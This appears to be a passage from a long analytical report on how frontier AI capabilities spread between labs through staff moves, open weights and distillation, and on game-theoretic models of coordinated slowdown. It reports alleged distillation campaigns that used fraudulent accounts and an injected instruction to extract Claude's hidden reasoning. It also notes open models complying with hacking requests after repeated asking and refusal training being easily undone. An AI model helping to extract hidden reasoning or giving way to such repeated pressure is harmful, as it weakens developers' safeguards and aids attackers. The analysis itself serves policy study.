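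The lags between the top labs have become much shorter since Cottier's study, and OpenAI and Anthropic can now overtake each other within weeks. This is partly because labs now work on the same problems at the same time, so a short gap doesn't prove that one learned from another. Newcomers still take a long time to catch up. Axios reported in November 2025 that training a frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might soon approach $1 billion. Although Thinking Machines had former OpenAI staff among its founders, its first model ranked thirteenth.

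Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which didn't seem to have played a part. His list of the ways models spread also leaves out job changes. That is a gap in the history, because Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3 and didn't need to wait for a paper to learn how.

### Where researchers go

Google trained many of the people who now compete with it. Pasricha found in *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies* that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had often worked on Google's research teams. Newer labs have continued the pattern. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

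The best recent figures, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In spring 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired two for each departure. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

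Zeki also found that 19.2 per cent of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6 per cent of its recruits. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but DeepMind would still gain specialists if it hired two people for each one who left. At that rate, 200 recruits would bring about 31 specialists, while 100 leavers would take about 19. The new specialists may not know DeepMind's methods as well as those who left.

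Earlier figures from the venture firm SignalFire show a similar flow towards Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over two years, DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent.

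Meta's hiring drive in the summer of 2025 gives some idea of what this know-how is worth. To staff a new unit called Superintelligence Labs, Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. By January 2026, the heads of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts, Mint reported.

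Such sums make sense for a company with many chips. If it spends $30 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes that compute 1 per cent more productive is worth $300 million a year. At a startup that spends $500 million, the same improvement is worth $5 million. The richest labs can therefore outbid a neolab for almost anyone, and researchers who join a neolab usually need another reason to stay, such as freedom to choose their own research or a large share of the company. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, saw the departures from Thinking Machines as part of this competition for researchers.

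Studies of the wider economy suggest that these moves do carry knowledge. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) mapped AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. A firm's position in the network helped to predict its later market value, even after allowing for its number of AI workers. Using the job histories of about 1.2 million American AI workers, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that the main drivers of diffusion are firms with few layers of management and firms that use the lean startup method, which means testing early versions of a product on customers and changing it quickly. A neolab with nothing to sell hardly fits the second description. The data also end in 2023, before investors funded most neolabs, and few of the 1.2 million workers had ever trained a frontier model.

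### What the courts can stop

A company can sue over stolen files, but it can do little about what departing staff remember. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*. xAI claims that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. Li never started at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer after xAI obtained a court order against him.

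xAI also sued OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI but had not shown that OpenAI itself acquired or used any secrets. Some American courts accept that a former employee will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a similar new job. California's courts, which cover most of the leading labs, don't.

xAI tried again, and in June Lin dismissed the case without allowing another attempt. She ruled that asking a recruit to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In July, xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make it pay more than $1 million in legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.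 The FBI has been pursuing a separate criminal case against Li.

Even with proof that someone took files, xAI would have struggled to show that OpenAI used them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a lawyer who follows the case, points out that the builders of large models can't fully explain how they work, so an outsider can hardly trace a model's ability to a particular stolen file. The article suggests using the speed of development as evidence instead. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of starting a rival with its code. The rival demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. Speed would be weaker evidence against a frontier lab,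 because frontier labs release new capabilities every few weeks.

More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and in July 2026 Apple sued the company over designs for consumer devices. OpenAI denies the claims and countersued in November, alleging that Apple had obtained OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Neither suit concerns AI models, but the courts will have to decide when hiring a competitor's staff becomes theft of trade secrets.

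Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies increasingly bring trade secret suits against competitors and former staff (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). As Li found, a suit can cost a person their job even when the claim against the new employer fails. That risk may make researchers more careful with files, but they keep their knowledge when they leave, and a neolab's founders can legally use most of it.

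### What labs publish and what they hold back

Neolabs differ widely in how much they publish, and about half have released code. Reflection AI plans to release open weights, while SSI publishes almost nothing. Singh reported that Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a platform that lets developers adapt models to their own uses.

Published code helps small developers more than large ones. Cottier estimates that a lack of open-source training code delayed a model by EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by two months, but delayed Meta's by only two weeks. Leading labs may learn more from a convincing demonstration than from code. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than any other factor to speed up the spread of similar models. If SSI announced a new training method and showed that it worked, OpenAI and Google would know which approach to pursue even if SSI published no code.

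The large labs have become more secretive. Cottier gave a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less openly, and events have supported him. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would benefit less from its research. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

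Competition explains much of this secrecy, but competition from neolabs probably explains little. Cottier made his forecast in 2022, before investors had funded most of them, and he based it on the labs' wish to protect their lead and commercial secrets and to avoid regulation and bad publicity. Secrecy may instead have helped the neolabs. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's tighter rules weakened one of its main attractions for scientists. People who can't publish their work have another reason to leave, and they take what they know of the unpublished results with them.

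### Would the know-how have moved anyway?

Most of this know-how might have moved even without neolabs. Three established companies took 60 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the past year, so neolabs took at most 40 per cent. The neolabs' actual share is smaller, because Microsoft and Mistral have also hired from DeepMind. Google also lost people to existing labs in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

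But neolabs may attract people whom rival labs could not. Dean had been at Google for 27 years and David Silver at DeepMind for nearly 13, and both had presumably received other offers. A new lab can also keep attracting staff long after its founding. Anthropic, founded in 2021, now hires more of the people who leave DeepMind than any other company does.

Staff who move can take good safety practice with them. Someone who has tested models for bioweapons risks can set up the same tests at a new lab, and people learn from colleagues to take worrying results seriously. But the new employer still decides whether to delay a release. Zeki's published figures don't separate safety researchers from the rest, so it's impossible to tell from them whether safety staff are moving towards careful labs or away from them.

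The same people may also get less done in small teams, since each team has to rebuild tools that a large lab already has. This objection is weaker when a team is copying existing work. Meta's core team for OPT-175B had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3, because they knew what they were trying to build and could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3.

### Estimating the effect of one departure

To estimate how much a recruit's knowledge speeds up a lab, start with one fact or method and ask what would have happened without the recruit. Let T be the months the lab would have needed to work it out alone, and A the months until it would have learned it from a paper or another source. Let L be the months the recruit needs to make it work there, and p the probability that nobody at the lab already knows it. Then

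months saved = p × (min(T, A) − L)

where min(T, A) is the smaller of the two, and the saving is zero if L is larger.

Suppose DeepMind discovers a better training method and a researcher leaves a month later, when the paper is ready but under a six-month embargo. Let T be six months, Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3, and let L be one month. If a lab has already hired five people from the same part of DeepMind, each with a 30 per cent chance of knowing the method, then p, the chance that none of them knows it, is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

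| Recipient | What DeepMind does | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with nobody else from DeepMind | Publishes after six months | 4 |
| Startup with nobody else from DeepMind | Publishes at once | 0 |
| Startup with nobody else from DeepMind | Never publishes | 5 |
| Rival with five earlier recruits | Publishes after six months | 0.7 |

Secrecy makes each departing employee more valuable to the lab that hires them. The estimate of the time saved is also very uncertain. If DeepMind never publishes, the saving could be anywhere from zero to 17 months, based on Cottier's range of one to 18 months for T.

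The formula works for facts because a second recruit from the same team mostly knows the same facts as the first. But skills often add to each other, because training a large model takes people who know about data, chips and software and are used to working together. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says that many researchers who leave to start a company bring friends along. Such a group could save a startup more time than the same people would if they joined one by one.

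Past cases can help check the numbers. Cottier's estimates imply that EleutherAI lost about three months for lack of training code and processed data, so a recruit who could have supplied both would have saved it at most three months. The WeRide approach compares how long a company took with how long independent development would have taken. If a company took ten weeks to do what would have taken a year independently, the know-how saved about ten months.

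Learning a method early helps a lab only if not knowing it was holding the lab back. A startup that can't get enough chips until 2028 gains little from learning one four months early in 2026. But when a researcher moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, saving a single month could decide which lab leads, so ordinary moves between the leading labs may speed up the race more than the founding of a neolab.

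A lab also loses skill when its staff leave. When Dean and his colleagues left Google for Discovery Loop, they moved from a company with huge amounts of compute to one that FutureSearch doesn't expect to reach the frontier until 2038, which probably slows the frontier slightly for now. If the startup fails early and its staff join OpenAI or Anthropic, some of what they learned at Google may still be new there.

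## Tracing capabilities that spread through open weights and copied outputs

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives its capabilities to anyone with the computers to run it, including people who could never have trained it. Rivals can also copy part of a closed model's ability by training on its answers. The number of labs affects both routes, because late entrants have the strongest reasons to publish weights, and every leading lab that sells access to a model gives rivals another one to copy.

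### Why late entrants publish

Few customers will pay for a closed model that ranks tenth. But if the developer publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own computers, keep their data private and adapt the model to a single task. The developer loses few sales by doing this, and it can still charge for hosting and support.

Many customers do switch to open-weight models. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that open-weight models reached about a third of usage by late 2025. Their share jumped after major releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and the gains lasted. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so the share among all AI users is probably much lower. But demand is strong enough that dozens of startups urged the Trump administration in July 2026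 not to ban or severely restrict foreign models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

Publishing also helps with hiring, because a startup that can't match the large labs' pay can offer researchers public credit for their work.

China's Commerce Ministry also says the country encourages its companies to share models with businesses worldwide, and that wider access benefits developing countries, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. NDTV adds that Meta, OpenAI and Mistral have also published weights.

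The commercial reason to publish weights weakens as a lab catches up. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, then released GPT-5 two days later and kept its weights closed. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but Epoch lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. A newcomer's plan to publish its weights is therefore a better guide to what it will do while it trails than to what it would do at the frontier.

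### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that sells a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all of these options for good, because copies sit on private computers it can't see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

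Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but it complied after being asked a few more times. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without any resistance in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Published models also become easier to run. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A company that misjudges an open model can only warn people about the mistake, which it could correct in a closed model.

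### How far behind open models are

Epoch's index combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch's researchers measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these estimates. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

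For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it between GPT-5, a closed model eight months older, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap of about 8 points was close to the average for the period.

The true gap may be wider. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that leading labs hold back some of their best models, which are therefore never scored. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests and suggested that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post cautions that many private tests use open models hosted by outside companies, which may run them badly and so exaggerate the difference.

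An average across all subjects can hide the abilities that matter most for safety, so AISI looked at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they don't include active defenders.

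| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Best open models | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

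It isn't clear whether open models are catching up overall. AISI's figures show them catching up in hacking, where it had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On Epoch's general index, the lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

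An open model can be months behind and still attract attackers because it is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with the weaker DeepSeek model.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities reach everybody. Each additional publisher can shorten that time, because it ends when the first publisher catches up. If each publisher's lag were equally likely to be anything from four to 16 months, defenders would have ten months on average with one publisher, seven with three and about five with ten.

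### One willing publisher is enough

Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that each lab able to publish it has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and going ahead. If the labs decide independently, the chance that at least one of n labs publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27 per cent with three labs and 65 per cent with ten. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group acts too often even if each member means well and usually judges correctly.

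The curse applies when publishing the model would be a mistake. If publishing would do good, extra labs make a good outcome more likely, and the same formula gives the size of the benefit.

Real labs don't decide independently, since they see the same evidence and work in the same markets. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that conditions favour publishing. If they do, each lab has a 40 per cent chance of publishing, and if they don't, each has a 2.5 per cent chance. Each lab's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one publishes is 22 per cent with three labs and 38 per cent with ten. If all the labs always made the same choice, that chance would be 10 per cent however many labs there were.

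A lab may also publish because nobody else has filled that part of the market, which would make labs' decisions negatively correlated. In the extreme case, where no two labs would both publish, if ten labs each had a 10 per cent chance of publishing, one of them would be certain to publish.

Competition can also change the 10 per cent. A late entrant needs a more capable release to get noticed when other labs are publishing too. Once one lab has published a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk, as several companies' safety frameworks already allow. That argument leads to more releases but doesn't affect the chance of the first.

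Only labs that have the model count towards n. For an ability that only OpenAI and Anthropic have, n is two, and neither publishes its best models. Six months later, several labs that routinely publish may have the same ability, in which case both n and each lab's chance of publishing will have gone up. A newcomer then adds to the danger only if it can publish something more capable than anything already available for download.

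One remedy is for each lab to give weight to what the others would decide. If publishing a model required a majority of labs to agree, three labs that each misjudge 10 per cent of the time would publish a harmful one 2.8 per cent of the time, and ten labs would do so about once in 7,000 times. Under this rule, a larger group would be safer. AI labs have no such arrangement.

### Copying a model through its answers

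Labs routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper version on the original's answers. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. The most valuable material for distillation is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which companies usually hide or show only in summary.

Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). By October it was accusing seven labs. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Alibaba's operators allegedly added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning,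 and used the results to train three generations of Qwen models. Anthropic also claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

OpenAI made similar accusations on 30 September, when it reported disrupting a campaign that involved more than 15,000 users and attributed the core of it to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Three weeks earlier, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency had alleged in a joint advisory that six named Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged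 model 'distillation'*.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that the US government is using security agencies to protect private commercial interests. Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation.

The reply about double standards doesn't address the allegations of fake accounts and hidden forwarding, which would break the terms of service even if distillation is normal. But the evidence for those allegations comes almost entirely from the accusers. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its counts are probably more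 reliable than its conclusions about what each lab did with the material. It also has a commercial interest, though it says it gave up significant revenue by blocking these customers.

Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), the total would be 151 billion. That is a small fraction of what a large model reads in its main training, but plenty for the later stage that teaches it how to reason and answer. So distillation might explain much of a lab's progress in reasoning, but the lab would still need chips and engineers for the rest.

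Anthropic claims that its new defences cut the extraction of reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, though it expects copyists to adapt. If distillation keeps Chinese models close behind, those trained after the change should fall further back. This is a rough test, because copyists can turn to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu, while developing GLM-5.3, gave up on Claude Fable 5 when its safeguards proved too strong and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot later moved to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but none of the three companies has confirmed this.

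Copying outputs can also let one careless lab undo the precautions of several careful ones. A copyist needs only one capable model with weak protection, so a new closed lab at the frontier adds to the spread if its defences are the weakest, even if it publishes nothing. A newcomer with a less capable model would add little, since copyists could learn from better ones.

### If every lab published everything at once

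Openness could also slow the race. In Gan's takeoff model, labs that keep their findings private hurry because a head start improves their chance of winning the prize and because each considers only its own share of the danger. Gan also supposes a case in which every lab publishes every capability finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier and reach the most powerful systems on the same date.

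The prize then stops rewarding speed. If one lab works harder, its findings speed up every lab equally, so each still has a 1/N chance of winning.

Each lab also starts to count the whole danger. Let z be the average share of compute that the N labs put into capability research, which now sets the pace for all of them. Let τ (tau) be the number of months saved by a small increase in z, per unit of increase, and H′ the hazard it adds, also per unit. If one lab raises its own share by a small amount, the average rises by only 1/N of that amount. The lab's effect on the arrival date and its effect on the danger both shrink by the same factor. With r as the monthly discount rate, the lab stops speeding up when

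H′/N = rτ/N, so H′/τ = r

The left side of the second equation is V, the value of a month of delay, and V = r is the condition for labs under a common rule. The number of labs, N, cancels out. With three labs, each would accept a month of delay under the rule if it removed 0.25 per cent of hazard, rather than the 8.3 per cent it requires in the race. Adding a fourth or a tenth lab would not change this threshold, provided it added no danger of its own.

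Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. One is that a lab has a head start for as long as it delays publication. With his baseline numbers, a six-month head start, the length of DeepMind's embargo on sensitive papers, would raise a lab's chance of beating two equally matched rivals to the prize from 33 to 44 per cent.

Labs also keep some research private, which restores their reason to hurry. Open weights fall far short of Gan's ideal here because a lab can publish a finished model while withholding its data, training methods and failed experiments. The labs that publish most are also months behind the leaders, which publish little. An open-weight newcomer therefore doesn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from getting ahead.

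The remaining problem is that the model doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign rivals. American labs could try to share findings only with one another, but they would need a way to keep those findings from everyone else. If Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is right, companies struggle to stop rivals from copying even models whose weights they don't release.

The danger in Gan's model is that a powerful system escapes its developers' control. He doesn't include the harm that people could do with published capabilities, so the unilateralist's curse and his result can both hold. The labs in the model also lose nothing by publishing, though a real company might lose customers and investors if it gave everything away.

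Partial copying might still weaken the race if it makes winning less profitable. In Gan's model, reducing the prize from three times the value of a surviving lab to exactly that value, with nothing else changed, cuts labs' capability research from 50 to 8 per cent of compute and the risk from 75 to 49 per cent. But a leader that expects competitors to copy each model within six months may instead release the next one sooner, because it earns most of its money before the copies arrive.

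### What defenders of open weights argue

Open weights let outsiders do safety research that closed models don't allow, including some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. This is an advantage because companies' claims about the safety of their models are hard to check. But a lab could give researchers access under controlled conditions without releasing the weights to everyone.

Open models can also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example,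 a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt.

Research by Epoch supports Papadatos on speed. A fix for a security flaw often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Open weights help defenders most when, like Hugging Face, they have skilled staff who can act at once. Attackers with the same model are a bigger problem for organisations that take months to install updates.

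Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers, which limits those suppliers' power. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does later, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America have become more active in AI development. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) links this to the availability of open tools, but acknowledges that evidence on the wider economic benefits is limited.

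Some benefits of open weights don't depend on publishing the most capable models. Many researchers, and businesses that want a stable, private system for handling documents, can often use a model that is a year old. Defenders have a stronger case for newer models, since they may face attackers who use the best ones. A lab could therefore publish most of its models and hold back those that cross a threshold in hacking or biology, but it would have to judge the threshold correctly, as would every other lab with an equally capable model.

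## Judging whether a larger group can still agree to slow down

Holding back a dangerous model protects people only if every other lab that has one also holds it back, and slowing down has the same problem. In Gan's takeoff model, three labs would all be better off at a far slower pace, but none of them would choose it alone. Whether rivals can slow down together depends on how much danger they see and how soon they can detect cheating. Early detection matters more as the group grows.

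### When two firms can hold each other back

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops can never restart. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), lets two firms change speed at any time. Each picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold.

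A firm's profit grows at a rate α while it works at full speed, and shrinks at a lower rate β while its rival does. Racing means both firms work at full speed forever, and pacing means both advance along the threshold at speed g.

In the simplest case, the yearly danger h is the same at any distance above the threshold. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year than when both pace, but they also face the danger h. If h is smaller than the extra growth, either firm can do better by racing, so pacing cannot last.

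Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and expects the other to race regardless. If it slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α a year in profit growth but avoids the danger until the other firm catches up. If h is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader slows down even though its rival won't, so constant racing cannot last either. The last column of the table uses illustrative values of 0.6 for α, 0.4 for β and 0.5 for g.

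| Yearly danger above the threshold | What is stable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 10% |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 10% to 30% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 30% |

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, as do faster safety progress and more patient firms. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

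Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. This comparison fits the top row of the table only loosely, because racing leaves both firms in that row better off. In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, and each will pace if it expects the other to, but both will race if they expect a race. These firms need more confidence in each other more than they need different incentives.

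In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops, sometimes after racing a little further, while a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level. If the threshold is very far behind, the leader never waits, because it would lose too much growth while the danger continued. A lab with a clear lead thus has to give it up to make the race safer, which is a lot to ask of a company that has just sold shares on the strength of that lead.

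### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs don't release their best systems immediately. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced its Navier–Stokes proof, Axios reported. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability brings profit and danger only once it is deployed, and the rival can't see it until then.

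A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race in secret for L years before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't close by racing at the same speed. A longer lag increases the lead and delays the punishment.

If the firms discount future profits at 25 per cent a year and the danger above the threshold is 15 per cent a year, pacing forever is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing in secret for L years and then openly is worth 5 + L times that profit. Pacing therefore survives if the lag L is at most 1.67 years, or 20 months. At a danger of 12 per cent, the longest lag is 8 months, and at 10 per cent there can be no lag at all. Above 30 per cent, pacing can survive any lag.

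Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and track its internal models. They give the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. These evaluators would shorten the time a lab could exceed a limit without being noticed, though they would not themselves limit any lab's speed.

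### What a third or a tenth firm changes

Fudenberg and Koh's game has two firms, so it doesn't show directly how a third would change the result. If more rivals joined but together took the same amount of profit from each firm as the single rival did, the two limits in the table would stay the same, because both compare a firm's own growth with the danger. But a lab that shares the lead with two others can't lower the danger by slowing down alone, as a lone leader can, because the fastest of the three would still advance the frontier. Each firm in the middle region also has to trust more rivals. If a firm thinks each rival is 90 per cent likely to pace, independently of the others, it can be only 39 per cent sure that nine rivals will all do so.

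Economists have a standard result on how group size affects cooperation, from firms that set prices repeatedly. Suppose n identical firms keep their prices high and share a total profit M in each period. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be what a pound of profit in the next period is worth today. Each firm's share, M/n, is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ) over all periods. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly the whole of M once, and then a price war leaves it with nothing. High prices last only if

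(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The discount factor must be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

A period here is the time the other firms take to notice a price cut and respond, so the condition also limits how long that can take. If n firms discount future profits at a rate ρ a year, the longest delay they can tolerate is −ln(1 − 1/n)/ρ. The table gives this delay for an ordinary discount rate of 10 per cent. The last column adds a 50 per cent chance each year that somebody wins the race for good, which makes future cooperation worth much less.

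| Firms | Discount factor needed | Longest delay at a 10% discount rate | Longest delay if the race may also end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.9 years | 10.5 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.1 years | 6.1 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.2 years | 3.4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 years | 1.6 months |

Ten firms that discount the future at ordinary rates could cooperate even if they took a year to catch a cheat. The number of firms becomes a serious obstacle when they expect the race to end soon, and AI labs do talk this way. In June 2026, according to Daily Sabah, OpenAI predicted that AI systems would be designing and training their successors by March 2028.

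The analogy with prices fails in several ways. A firm that cuts its price takes the whole market at once, but a lab that speeds up only improves its odds of winning. In Gan's model, a month's head start over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 35 per cent, so cheating is much less tempting than the formula assumes. On the other hand, a lead in AI can outlast the punishment for cheating, whereas a price war wipes out the cheat's advantage.

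The price game also leaves out shared danger. Sellers who start a price war lose money, but labs that race to punish a cheat put themselves at risk, so their threat to do so may not be believable. Above the upper limit in Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms don't need the threat, because the leader slows down anyway. The price game's formula also treats the firms as equals, although a startup in thirteenth place cannot take OpenAI's market by working faster. The price game is good evidence that each additional equal firm makes cooperation more fragile, but its figures of 0.67 and 0.9 aren't thresholds for AI labs.

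### One lab's restraint against a common rule

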